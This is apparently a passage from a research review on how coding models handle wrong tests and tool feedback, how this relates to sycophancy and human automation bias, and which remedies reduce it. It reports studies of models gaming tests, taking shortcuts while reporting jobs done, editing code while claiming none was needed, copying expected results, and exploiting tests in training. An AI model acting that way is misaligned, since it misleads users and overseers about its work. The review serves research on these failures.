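None of the differences in tasks solved was statistically significant, but this doesn't prove the tests were worthless. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. Token use changed much more clearly, with Kimi using 49% fewer input tokens when it wrote no test files.

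GPT-5.2's total stayed the same because it solved 27 tasks that it had previously failed and failed 27 that it had previously solved. The new tests could have helped on some tasks and misled the model on others. Ordinary variation between runs could also produce this pattern, and the researchers ran each task only once per instruction.

Shared mistakes are only one possible reason for the small effect. Agents that wrote no new test files could still run the project's existing tests or try short pieces of code. Many of the new files also weren't tests in the usual sense. On solved tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of 20 statements that printed values and only five that checked a condition. A printed value can be useful, but the model still has to decide whether it is right, and it may rely on the same mistaken reading.

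### Recognising an independent check

An independent check should derive its expected result from the specification. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) describes the common advice to turn each clause of a specification into a test. For `second_largest`, the clause to test is "distinct". If a list contains at least two different values, the second-largest distinct value must be smaller than the largest. The model can check this without working out any individual answers:

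```python
import random

for _ in range(1000):
    values = [random.randint(1, 5) for _ in range(4)]
    if len(set(values)) > 1:
        assert second_largest(values) < max(values)
```

About a third of these lists repeat their largest value and also contain other values. For those lists, the version without `set` returns the largest value, so the assertion fails almost immediately. The check is incomplete, because a program that returned the smallest value would pass. A model that still misses the word "distinct" would also have no reason to write this check, so rereading the task's wording matters more than the number of random lists.

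A useful check must also be able to contradict the feedback. Suppose the program is correct but the faulty test expects 5 for [5, 5, 3]. The same rule applies to the test's expected value. Since 5 isn't smaller than 5, the test conflicts with the specification. Other checks that the model might try are less useful:

| Check | Could it show that the test is wrong? |
|---|---|
| Run the faulty test again | No, it still expects 5 |
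| Run the program and copy its answer, 3, into a new test | No, this only restates that the program and the faulty test disagree |
| Ask for new tests in a conversation that includes the faulty test | Perhaps, but the model may reinterpret the specification to fit the test |
| Work out the answer in a new conversation from the specification and the input | Yes, if the model notices "distinct" |

When a test and a program disagree, either could be wrong. GPT-4o's mistaken test for HumanEval/135 contradicted a correct program, so a model should check an unexpected result against the problem statement before it changes anything.

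The result of the check should also affect what the model does next. If `second_largest` breaks the rule, the model should restore `set`. If only the test's expected value breaks the rule, the model should keep the program and report the conflict. The check has no effect if the model works out the correct value in its reasoning but then reports the tool's wrong one. An experimenter could test for this by changing only the result of the check and seeing whether the model's next action changes.

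Sion and April's study accidentally produced an example of a check that worked. Their harness ran some of the verifier's tests without the arguments they needed, so those tests failed on every program. In one run, Sonnet 5.5 received several of these failures, identified the missing arguments as the cause and left its correct program unchanged.

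## How this compares with sycophancy and human overreliance

A test may wrongly expect `second_largest` to return 5 for [5, 5, 3], or a user may make the same mistake and write, "That should be 5." If a coding model responds to either by deleting `set`, it damages the program in the same way. Researchers would call deferring to the user sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's stated view or wishes against the evidence. If both mistakes have the same cause, training that makes a model less sycophantic might also stop it from following wrong tests.

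### Giving up correct answers to a user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. After an assistant answered a question, the researchers replied that the answer didn't seem right and asked whether it was sure. The assistants often apologised for correct answers, and sometimes replaced them with wrong ones. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions. In another test, the user suggested a wrong answer but said they were unsure of it, which lowered accuracy by up to 27%.

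Many assistants learn partly from human preferences. People compare pairs of responses, a preference model learns to predict their choices, and training rewards the assistant for responses that the preference model scores highly. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of responses for 23 features, then estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But people also favoured truthful responses, and no single feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

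The preference model behind Claude 2 rated a persuasive sycophantic response above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually rated the correction higher when that came with an explanation, but for the hardest misconceptions it still favored the sycophantic response 45% of the time. Preference data can therefore reward sycophancy, but it isn't the only cause, because Claude 2 was already sycophantic before training with the preference model began.

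In later work, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found a weaker signal. They count agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim calls for correction, which parallels the distinction between reliance and overreliance. The preferred response was the more agreeable of the pair more often than it was the less agreeable, by 10.6 points in the dataset that Sharma and colleagues had analysed, 8.6 in a second and 1.5 in a third. This gap was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

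### Users who are wrong about code

Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, tested coding agents on both kinds of conflict. Each agent received a small repository and a one-line instruction. In some scenarios, a test conflicted with the code and the agent had to find out which was wrong, or the agent could finish only part of the job and should have said so. In others, the user insisted on something that the repository's documentation contradicted. Parikh ran each of 14 configurations (Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and eleven models in the OpenCode harness) three times on each of six scenarios, then compared the agents' file changes with what they told the user.

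The paper combines the test-versus-code runs with the unfinished jobs, for 12 runs per configuration. Most configurations never took a shortcut and then reported the job as done, but Codex and Gemini CLI did so twice. The agents differed much more in how they responded to false claims from users. Claude Code, Opus 5, Fable 5 and Kimi K3 never went along with the user without mentioning the contradiction. Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in all six of their replies. In Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in three of six, so the harness may matter too, although six replies are too few to be sure.

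Codex therefore rarely took shortcuts in its work but always gave in to the user. The two counts measure different things, so this difference doesn't show that the behaviours are separate. The count of shortcuts might leave out an agent that honestly broke correct code to satisfy a wrong test, and the count of giving in to the user would leave out an agent that followed the user's false claim but pointed out the contradiction.

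A model may also follow a user's instruction when it has good evidence that the user is wrong. *SWE-Journey* (2026), which evaluates coding assistants over long conversations, describes cases where a model had established the correct facts about a repository but still followed an incorrect instruction. Similarly, Sonnet 4.6 edited code even after identifying that the bug was already fixed.

Users can also include false information in a request without insisting on it. *Refining Critical Thinking in LLM Code Generation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on a new set of 1,800 faulty coding problems. The models reported between 12% and 57% of the faults when they weren't told to look for them, and between 46% and 81% when told to check the problem for errors first.

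In two-thirds of these problems, however, the fault was missing information, which doesn't test agreement with a false claim. In the remaining 600, which contained misleading comments or hints, the models reported 14% to 59% of the faults without the instruction and 37% to 86% with it. GPT-4.1 went from 29% to 86%, so it could evidently detect many false statements that it didn't mention by default. The instruction may also have led models to find fault with sound problems, but Li and colleagues didn't try it on the original problems. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

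### Requests that contain no false claim

Some researchers extend the idea of sycophancy to pointless work. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues, 2026) studied refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. Using Codex and Claude Code, the researchers had five models refactor 60 Java codebases ten times in a row. A simulated user kept asking for more refactoring but never said what to improve.

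The code was already fairly clean, and most of the measured improvement came in the first turn. Yet only 454 of the 3,000 turns ended without an edit. On 50 short algorithm programs, the models changed between 8 and 31 times the original number of lines before they first left the code alone or ran out of turns. Claude Opus 4.8 stopped earliest, after about three turns on average, but when the user asked again it resumed editing and changed a further 6.7 times the original number of lines. In a smaller test with GPT-5.5, more reasoning didn't eliminate the repeated editing.

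Jiang and colleagues also report that models edited code while saying that it needed no changes. They report that Opus 4.8, on the ten larger codebases, did so in 71.7% of the turns in which it made such a statement. This figure is doubtful. They identified the statements with a keyword search, and 28% of the turns it flagged across the whole experiment included an edit. They count these turns as contradictions, but they also treat them as the search's errors when they assess its precision. Some of the contradictions are probably real, but readers can't tell how many from the published figures.

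The unnecessary edits are better established, but they are evidence that the model did what the user asked, not that it believed anything false. A model might reasonably infer that a user who asks for a seventh round of changes wants more changes.

A request can also reveal the result the user hopes for. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, had Claude Code and Codex rerun the analyses from 54 published papers. In 10 of the 221 tasks, necessary data or code was missing, so the correct response was to say that the result couldn't be reproduced. The researchers then gave the agents the published paper as well, and later added a confirmatory prompt telling them to explore defensible alternative analyses and select the results closest to the paper's. The table shows how often the agents responded correctly on those 10 tasks.

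| What the agent received | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Data and code | 100% | 100% |
| Data, code and the paper | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Data, code, the paper and the confirmatory prompt | 70.0% | 60.0% |

Alizadeh and colleagues describe the effect of the prompt as a fall from 100% to 70% for Claude Code and from 90% to 60% for Codex. The two baselines differ, because Claude Code's 100% comes from runs without the paper. Compared with runs that included the paper, Codex did worse with the prompt and Claude Code did slightly better. Each percentage is based on only 30 answers, from three runs of ten tasks.

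With access to the paper's published numbers, Claude Code agents tended to copy the expected result when they should have reported that they couldn't produce one. GPT-4o made a similar mistake when it changed a correct program to match a wrong expected value in its own test. No user pressed the model to agree in either case, so a target number alone can lead to this kind of mistake.

### What research on people adds

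Psychologists studied overreliance on machines long before language models existed. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) distinguishes misuse, which is relying on automation too much, from disuse, which is neglecting it when it would help. Automation bias is a form of misuse in which people let an automated cue replace their own search for information. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) demonstrated it with a simulated flight task in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* Some participants had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. They missed events that the aid failed to point out (errors of omission) and followed wrong recommendations that contradicted fully reliable instruments in front of them (errors of commission).

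A coding model makes an error of commission when it breaks a correct program after a test wrongly fails it. If it stops checking because a wrong program has passed, the error is closer to one of omission.

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kuehl and colleagues, 2023) scores responses to good and bad advice separately. A person answers alone, sees the AI's advice and then gives a final answer. Relative AI reliance is how often the person switches to the right answer when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep the right answer when their first answer was right and the advice was wrong. These measures cover two of the four cases for coding models.

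| Program and verdict | Corresponding human error | Measure for people | Measure for coding models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right program, true pass | Abandoning a confirmed answer | Neither | Break rate after true passes |
| Right program, false failure | Commission | Relative self-reliance | 100% minus the break rate after false failures |
| Wrong program, true failure | Disuse | Relative AI reliance | Fix rate after true failures |
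| Wrong program, false pass | Omission | Neither | Fix rate after false passes |

The comparison with how people use advice is weakest when a test correctly reports a failure. Good advice usually includes the right answer, so a person who ends up wrong has probably rejected it. A failed test often shows only that something is wrong, and a model can accept this and still be unable to fix the program. A low fix rate is therefore evidence of disuse only if the model dismisses the failure or leaves the program unchanged.

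The explanations for human overreliance may not apply to models either. A common explanation of automation bias is that people want to save effort, but that can't easily explain agents like the one that ran an average of 18 more commands after its tests had passed.

Software engineers seem fairly cautious about accepting model-written code. In the survey *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), only a minority said they would put such code into production without human review. Many did turn to language models first for help, which the survey counts as a sign of overreliance. But a survey of habits can't show whether engineers follow these tools' advice when the evidence contradicts it.

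Human overreliance and model sycophancy can also reinforce each other. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) gave novices code with deliberate errors to fix, and in one condition the assistant had instructions to affirm their mistaken beliefs and never correct them. A novice who trusts such an assistant takes its agreement as evidence of being right. A model is in much the same position when its own tests repeat its misreading of the specification.

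### Whether the two behaviours share a cause

A wrong test or a wrong user can lead a model to abandon a correct answer, but revising isn't equally mistaken in both cases. Suppose a program is right with probability 0.9, and a user objects to 60% of wrong programs and 30% of right ones. An objection then lowers the probability that the program is right to 0.82, whereas a failed test with a 5% false-failure rate lowered it to 0.36 in the earlier example. The model may well be right to revise after the failed test but wrong to revise after the objection.

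Unlike tests, users also have the authority to change the specification. Someone who writes "That should be 5" may be misreading the word "distinct" or may have decided that duplicates should count after all. Following the user is a mistake only in the first case.

Even so, the same process could cause both behaviours if models weigh every claim by how credible its source seems. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found evidence for this by attributing the same false claims to different sources. Models followed a claim far more often when it came from an apparently credible outside source than when it was the user's own belief, and they followed the user somewhat more often than a neutral third party. Most models also shifted towards an answer nearly as much when a user merely said a tool had returned it as when the tool returned it directly.

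*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in nine models. The models accepted wrong answers from tools more often than from users, but they accepted users' wrong answers more often when the user described a computation. Whether the tool was called a calculator or Python made little difference. Models also respond to human credentials. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) found that identical answers shifted models' judgements more when the prompt credited them to human experts than to friends or other language models, although the answers were uninformative on average.

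The wording around a claim can matter as much as whether a tool delivers it. In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 for the colour code assigned to an item, which it could learn only from the conversation. The model never gave a false code that appeared only in one of its own earlier messages. It gave false codes from a tool result in 14 of 24 trials, and in 7 of 24 when Bronder repeated the experiment. But when the user announced two records in advance and told the model to inspect both, it gave the false code in all 60 trials where the code appeared in plain text and in 57 of 60 where it appeared in a tool result.

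These trials measure adoption rather than overreliance, because the model had no evidence against the codes. In a separate run, Bronder offered the model a reliable way to check them. The model used the check in all 144 conversations and never gave a false code.

Difficulty also seems to affect both sycophancy and reliance on tool feedback. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) asked models to prove false theorems made by altering competition problems. GPT-5 produced a proof in 47.7% of cases where it couldn't solve the original problem, and in 21.5% where it could. Models likewise accepted more wrong results from a code executor for logarithms than for addition. This similarity is only weak evidence of a common cause, since any sensible reasoner would rely more on others when unsure of its own answer. The pattern also doesn't hold for every model. GPT-OSS-120B accepted false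 theorems at almost the same rate whether it could solve the original problem (42.4%) or not (43.2%).

Other results are hard to explain by credibility alone. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that adding a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points, averaged over 14 models. Who the user is has little bearing on whether a claim is true, so this increase looks like a social effect. But social approval doesn't explain every case either, since models in *ImpossibleBench* passed contradictory tests that no user had endorsed.

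Sycophancy and reliance on tools may also be changing at different speeds. Parikh put 38 models under social pressure, such as a user insisting that 5 × 9 = 54. The oldest third gave in 43% of the time, compared with 23% for models released since mid-2025. Yet in experiments by Yang and colleagues, some recent models still often adopted wrong numbers from a code executor. These models rejected nearly all of the same numbers when a user supplied them, though the conditions were somewhat different.

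The evidence best fits a partly shared cause for sycophancy and reliance on tests. Models seem to weigh claims from users and tools by how credible they appear. Social pressure seems to add to the influence of users, and instructions or training on tests seem to add to the influence of tests. The relative size of these effects is unknown. Training could instead produce the two behaviours separately, since preference training can reward a model for pleasing people, while training on test results rewards it for passing tests, whatever people think of the program.

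### Training on one and testing the other

A stronger test would be to change one behaviour through training and check whether the other changes too. Yang and colleagues trained models to resist wrong search results, but they didn't report whether those models also became less sycophantic.

An experimenter could train three copies of one coding model on the same programs. The first copy would practise with users who are sometimes wrong about a program, and the second with tests that are sometimes wrong. The third would receive only correct feedback, to show what extra practice does by itself. The users and tests would have to be right fairly often, or the first two copies could succeed by rejecting every correction. The experimenter would evaluate all three copies on new programs, with feedback from both users and tests.

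| Effect of training with users on the response to tests | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Fewer right programs broken, as many wrong ones fixed | A shared cause |
| Fewer right programs broken, fewer wrong ones fixed | General reluctance to revise |
| No change | Separate causes, or training that was too narrow |

The copy trained on wrong tests should likewise become better at handling wrong users. If neither copy improves on the other's task, the experimenter should check that each can handle new wording from its own source. We can learn little about how a model would treat a test if it has only learned to resist one particular phrase from users.

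Users and tests should also be equally reliable, and the model should know how reliable they are. Otherwise it might have good reason to treat them differently. Finally, users should make claims only about what the existing specification means. If a user could introduce a new requirement, the experiment would penalise the model for rightly following it.

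## Getting a model to check before it follows

Retraining a model to be more careful with tests is expensive. Researchers have also tried cheaper methods, such as adding a sentence to the prompt or setting a rule for when to stop revising. A useful method makes the model follow wrong feedback less often without making it much worse at using correct feedback.

How to weigh the benefit against the cost depends on how often the feedback is wrong. Suppose a share w of the feedback is wrong, and a remedy prevents s percentage points of errors on wrong feedback but adds c points on right feedback. It is worth having when

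w × s > (1 − w) × c

If a remedy raises the score by 10 points when feedback is wrong and lowers it by 1 point when feedback is right, it helps overall only when more than one in 11 pieces of feedback is wrong. If only 2% are wrong, it does more harm than good.

### Instructions to compare, verify or disclose

Yang and colleagues repeated their tests of corrupted tools on six models, adding one instruction to the prompt each time. For the code executor, the instructions were roughly these:

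- Compare: before answering, compare the executor's result with what you know, the constraints of the task and any result you can derive yourself.
- Verify: if the result conflicts with any of these, make one substantially different check, and don't just run the same code again.
- Disclose: if the evidence conflicts, give the user the competing values and the basis for each, and say which one you use.

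| Added instruction | Accuracy with correct returns | Adoption of small errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 40.2% |
| Compare | 100.0% | 31.2% |
| Verify | 99.9% | 30.4% |
| Disclose | 99.9% | 38.6% |

The verify instruction prevented about a quarter of the adoptions with no measurable downside, but the effects of both instructions varied widely between models. GPT-5.4 mini's adoption rate fell from 48.8% to 23.7% with the compare instruction and only to 41.3% with verify. For GPT-5.4 nano, verify worked better, lowering the rate from 60.4% to 31.3%, while compare lowered it to 53.3%. Gemma-4-31B and Muse Glimmer, which adopted the fewest errors to begin with, did not improve with either. A developer would need to test the wording on the model in use.

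The verify instruction has two weaknesses in this experiment. It applies only when the model detects a conflict, and a model that hasn't estimated the answer may not detect one. Also, a different program run on the same executor returns a number corrupted by the same factor, so the model has to do the arithmetic itself or test the executor on a known answer. This may be why verify cut adoption from 21.6% to 8.0% for addition but only from 66.6% to 58.7% for logarithms. In a project with a single faulty test, a second check would usually not share the fault, so the instruction might help more there.

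Lower adoption doesn't necessarily mean more correct answers, and the published results for these instructions don't include accuracy with corrupted returns. Adoption is also a poor measure of the disclose instruction, which is mainly meant to make the model warn the user.

In web search, the compare instruction lowered accuracy from 94.2% to 90.9% when results were correct, while verify left it unchanged. Nearly all of the loss came from Qwen3-30B, which dropped from 90.7% to 71.5%. In the corrupted condition, that model received the planted answer in only 204 of 418 runs with compare, against 381 with verify, so it had probably begun to answer from memory instead of searching. On questions where models received the planted answer both with and without compare, the instruction reduced adoption of that answer by 5.3 points on average. By the formula above, that benefit would outweigh a 3.3-point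 loss only if more than 38% of searches returned false answers, even if every avoided error became a correct answer.

### Reliability labels and further training

Yang and colleagues tested two other remedies on search alone, so the results are only indirect evidence about code. One was to attach a reliability label to every search result and tell the model to consider it. With a label of 0.10, the six models still adopted 71.5% of the planted answers, compared with 75.4% with no label. The rate was 70.3% with the label "low" and 74.9% with "high". Without the instruction to consider the labels, no label had a statistically reliable effect on the average rate.

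A "low" label might also lead a model to reject a correct result, but these tests don't show whether it does, because all the labelled searches contained planted answers. The equivalent for code would be to tell the model a test suite's measured false-failure rate. The models responded only weakly to a label of 0.10, which suggests that they would not make full use of that rate.

The other remedy was further training on small sets of search examples. The researchers tried four methods on three open models:

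- Imitation trained the model on 194 successful runs with correct search results.
- Imitation with resistance added 64 runs in which a model had rejected a planted answer.
- Preference training used 327 pairs of responses and favoured the one that rejected the planted answer.
- Reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers, whether the search results were correct or corrupted.

Each cell gives the change in adoption and then the change in accuracy with correct results, in percentage points.

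| Method | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | −1.2, −1.2 | +12.1, −11.0 | −6.1, −7.2 |
| Imitation with resistance | −4.5, −2.2 | +9.7, −8.9 | +4.4, −3.6 |
| Preference training | −4.8, −1.7 | −1.4, −0.7 | −1.1, −0.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | −2.5, −0.7 | +2.4, +0.2 | +0.8, 0.0 |

Preference training lowered adoption in all three models, but only the reduction for Qwen3-30B was too large to explain by chance in the choice of questions. The imitation examples came from Qwen3-30B, which may be why training on them harmed GPT-OSS-20B so much. Commercial training uses far more than the few hundred examples used here, so these results don't rule out a larger effect from the same methods.

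### Why an internal signal didn't produce correct answers

A classifier could tell corrupted tool returns from correct ones by a model's activations. Yang and colleagues used activation steering to test whether that difference could change the model's behaviour. They calculated the average difference between the model's activations after corrupted and correct returns, then added a multiple of it to the activations while the model wrote its answer. In principle, this should make the model respond to any return as if it were corrupted.

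They tested this on 100 arithmetic problems that they had not used to calculate the difference. A strength of zero means no steering.

| Model | Strength | Adopted the error | Correct despite the error | No usable answer | Correct with a working tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 0 | 58 | 23 | 0 | 100 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.25 | 45 | 29 | 0 | 100 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1 | 3 | 2 | 38 | 10 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0 | 28 | 17 | 0 | 100 |
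| Gemma-4-31B | 0.25 | 25 | 7 | 0 | 99 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1 | 23 | 10 | 10 | 24 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0 | 46 | 28 | 23 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.25 | 42 | 29 | 27 | 99 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1 | 31 | 27 | 41 | 87 |

Weak steering reduced Qwen3-30B's adoptions by 13 but increased its correct answers by only six. Even with a sign that a number was wrong, the model still had to calculate the right one, a logarithm or a power, within a tight limit on generated text. In GPT-OSS-20B, the strongest steering reduced adoptions by 15 and increased unusable answers by 18, with no gain in correct ones.

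The difference the classifier detects may also have little to do with how the model decides whether to trust a result. Steering Gemma-4-31B in the opposite direction at a strength of 0.5 should have made corrupted returns seem more normal, but the model's correct answers rose from 17 to 36 and its adoptions hardly changed, so the direction evidently doesn't work as a simple control for suspicion.

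### Feedback that a model can check

A tool's developer can also make feedback easier to check by including a counterexample, which is a specific input on which the program supposedly fails, such as [5, 5, 3]. The model can confirm that the specification allows this input, run the program on it, and compare the output with what the specification requires. If the feedback is only the word "FAILED", the model has to redo the verifier's work to confirm it. A single valid counterexample proves that a program is wrong, but a program may still be wrong when no counterexample has been found.

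*Beyond the Verdict* describes a case in which a counterexample overturned an official verdict. The task was to construct an array with given minimum and maximum values over certain ranges, and the program had passed every official test. A trained reviewer model called ARBITER found that the program used zero to mean "no minimum required", so it ignored any requirement that the minimum be exactly zero. ARBITER submitted a one-element example with that requirement, and the program reported that no suitable array existed, although [0] is one. Anyone can confirm the error by hand, without deciding whether to trust ARBITER or the official tests more.

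Counterexamples can also make repair much easier. In *Counterexamples as Feedback for Agent Self-Correction*, Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash Preview write regular expressions, patterns that accept some text strings and reject others. Each of 30 tasks had a written description and 24 test strings. When a pattern failed, the counterexamples were up to two strings it had wrongly rejected and two it had wrongly accepted.

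| Feedback after a failure | Tasks solved, of 30 |
|---|---|
| None (one attempt) | 5 |
| General request to correct the pattern | 8 |
| Number of failed tests | 7 |
| Counterexamples | 27 |

All conditions except the first allowed up to four attempts. The model used slightly fewer attempts with counterexamples than with the other two kinds of feedback, so extra attempts can't explain the difference.

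However, the counterexamples came from the same 24 strings used to decide whether a task was solved. In a longer run with up to seven attempts, the model passed the original tests on all 30 tasks. Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy then searched for more strings on which the model's pattern disagreed with the reference pattern, and let the model make repairs. Only 23 of the 30 patterns (77%) were left with no disagreements that the search could find.

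Some of the success may also have come from learning what the tests required. One description began "Contains 'dog'", and the model's first successful pattern accepted any string containing that word. Further counterexamples led the model to a pattern that accepted only the word "dog" itself or a single letter, digit or underscore. The new pattern satisfied the tests better, even though the first was closer to the ordinary meaning of "contains". The study shows how useful counterexamples are for repair, but it never gave the model a false one, so it doesn't show whether models check them.

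### When a diagnosis helps more

ARBITER's feedback gives a different result. *Beyond the Verdict* tested combinations of ARBITER's verdict, diagnosis and counterexample on problems from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad. Two models revised their code up to eight times. The table gives average scores out of 100 when the model kept the first version that ARBITER accepted, or the eighth revision if ARBITER accepted none.

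| Feedback | Qwen3.6-35B, easy | Medium | Hard | GPT-OSS-120B, easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and counterexample | 90.1 | 62.4 | 6.4 | 95.8 | 84.0 | 26.3 |
| Verdict and diagnosis | 95.6 | 66.4 | 12.3 | 93.3 | 85.0 | 32.8 |
| All three | 93.1 | 62.4 | 11.0 | 94.7 | 86.6 | 30.4 |

The diagnosis did better than the counterexample in five of these six comparisons, and in five of six others that allowed eight submissions and counted the best score. Adding the counterexample to the diagnosis brought no consistent gain. No condition gave ARBITER's verdict alone, so the experiment can't show how much the diagnosis or the counterexample improved on it.

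The form of the counterexample probably explains much of the contrast with the regular expressions. In the regular expression task, the model was given a short string and told whether the pattern should accept it. ARBITER supplied the source code of a program that prints an input, without the correct output, so the model had to work out both the input and the answer. ARBITER also gave no counterexample in about half of the reviews for Qwen3.6-35B and nearly three-quarters of those for GPT-OSS-120B, mostly because it gives none when it accepts a program.

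A good diagnosis can also help with the repair. Three competitive programmers audited 400 of ARBITER's diagnoses and found that 163 correctly identified a bug. Of those, 82.2% pointed to the cause in the code and 54.0% also described the correct behaviour. But 65 of the 400 were wrong, including 37 that claimed an unconfirmed bug in a program with full marks.

Running the counterexample that comes with a diagnosis helps sort good diagnoses from bad ones. Among programs that compiled, the counterexample broke the program for 71.6% of correct diagnoses and 10.3% of incorrect or empty ones. It therefore makes sense to run the counterexample before using the diagnosis to guide a repair. Replaying JBMC's counterexamples in real Java similarly exposed the impossible ones.

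This precaution had little chance to help in the refinement experiment, because ARBITER rejected only 2.8% to 3.6% of correct programs. A model could therefore follow nearly every rejection and still do well. The scores measure how useful mostly correct feedback is, but provide little evidence of how models respond to incorrect feedback.

### Rules for keeping a correct program

Repeated revision can damage a correct program even when the feedback is accurate. In *Looping Is Not Reliability*, Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B, a small 2024 model, revise programs for 30 HumanEval tasks three times each, whether or not they were already correct. With accurate, detailed test reports, 82.0% of the programs were correct after one revision, 67.3% after two and 69.3% after three. By the third revision, 85.3% of runs had produced a correct program at some point, so 16.0% had produced one but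 ended with an incorrect one.

*Beyond the Verdict* reports a similar loss with a newer model. When Qwen3.6-35B had to revise its code eight times without outside feedback, its average score on medium problems fell from 52.4 to 38.9. GPT-OSS-120B improved from 62.8 to 75.9 under the same rule, so forced revision doesn't harm every model.

Feedback can also go out of date. Suppose a model fixes `second_largest` by adding `set`, but the harness resends the failure report from the earlier version. The report lists the correct expected value, 3, but it also lists a returned value of 5, which only the old program produced.

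Gao and colleagues measured the effect by giving a model correct programs for 27 tasks and one chance to revise each program, with permission to leave it unchanged. They ran each task five times with each kind of feedback, for 135 trials per kind. The table shows how many trials ended without a correct program.

| Feedback | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Current verdict only | 0 | 4 |
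| Current detailed report | 5 | 4 |
| None | 0 | 10 |
| Neutral text as long as the outdated report | 2 | 17 |
| Outdated failure report | 12 | 34 |

For the larger model, the outdated report raised the failure rate by 22.2 points compared with a current one, a statistically significant difference. Part of the increase may come from having any long, unhelpful text in the prompt, since neutral text also led to 17 failures. The difference between the outdated report and neutral text was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

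One task was to encrypt text by shifting each letter four places, but an earlier, faulty version of the program had shifted letters by 12. Given the old report on that version, Qwen2.5-7B changed the correct shift back to 12 in all five trials. This is clear overreliance, because the current program already produced the report's expected outputs, which were still correct. The 14-billion-parameter model did not make this mistake, but it broke programs for more of the other tasks than the 7B model did.

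A harness can prevent this without relying on the model's judgement. It can attach a fingerprint of the program, called a hash, to each test report and reject any report whose hash doesn't match the current version. It should also accept "no change" as a reply. All five of the smaller model's failures after current reports were replies that said the work was done and contained no code, which the experiment counted as broken programs.

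Gao and colleagues also compared stopping rules by applying them to the 900 recorded runs of the three-revision experiment. The runs covered six kinds of feedback, including outdated reports and reversed verdicts. Each rule accepted the first version that met its condition.

| Condition for stopping | Accepted | Wrong among those accepted | Accepted and correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model says it is done | 99.8% | 29.5% | 70.3% |
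| The model says it is done and visible tests pass | 79.7% | 2.4% | 77.8% |
| A 14-billion-parameter model approves | 79.4% | 4.6% | 75.8% |
| Extra tests pass | 78.8% | 0% | 78.8% |
| That model approves, extra tests pass and the feedback is current | 38.4% | 0% | 38.4% |

Requiring the visible tests to pass removed most of the wrong acceptances. It also increased the number of correct programs accepted, because the model often stopped too early without this requirement. The error rate of zero with the extra tests is optimistic, since those tests come from the same benchmark as the hidden tests. The researchers calculate that the true rate could be as high as 9.5%. The strictest rule, which also required current feedback, accepted half as many programs as the same rule without that requirement. This is probably because three of the six kinds of feedback were outdated or absent, so the rule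 excluded those runs by design.

A live trial gave a better estimate of how many repairs are lost to the safeguards. The harness checked that feedback was current, accepted a change only if the extra tests passed, and otherwise kept the last good version. Starting from correct programs, Qwen2.5-7B broke 13 of 135 without these safeguards and none with them. Starting from wrong programs, it repaired 100 of 135 without them and 93 with them. At these rates, the safeguards leave more programs correct overall if more than about 35% of the starting programs are correct. This threshold is rough because all 13 breakages came from three tasks. In a larger test on 24 repository bugs, the agents completed too few tasks for a useful comparison.

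### Training on imperfect rewards

Wrong verdicts can also affect a model through its training. The experiments that randomly flipped test results during training, such as those in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how well models solved problems afterwards. But a model could get better at programming and still abandon correct programs when a test is wrong.

Some developers try to remove bad rewards before training. *The Verification Horizon* describes an agent that inspects each training task and judges whether the instructions are clear and the tests match them. Tasks that a model never solved were much more likely to be faulty, so persistent failure partly reflected bad tests rather than difficulty. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on two software benchmarks and made little difference on a third.

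Even sound tests can reward the wrong behaviour. An automated review found signs of overfitting to visible tests in 30.0% of training runs. Adding the task filter and a monitor that watched the agent's actions cut the share of benchmark tasks solved through illegitimate shortcuts from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share solved legitimately rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. This shows that better rewards can make models exploit tests less, but not that the model became better at recognising a false failure.

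Models that write their own tests need a reward for useful ones. Nunez and Najafirad (2026), in *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, reward a test only when better programs tend to pass it and worse ones tend to fail, so a test that favors worse programs earns nothing. They use a set of trusted tests to determine which programs are better. If a test earned credit whenever programs passed it, the model could write one that every program passes. Training a single model to write both programs and tests in this way raised the average share of problems solved on the first attempt from 30.2% to 35.9% at 7 billion parameters, and from 35.8% to 42.9% at 14 billion. The models received no feedback in that evaluation, so the gains aren't evidence of how they would use it.

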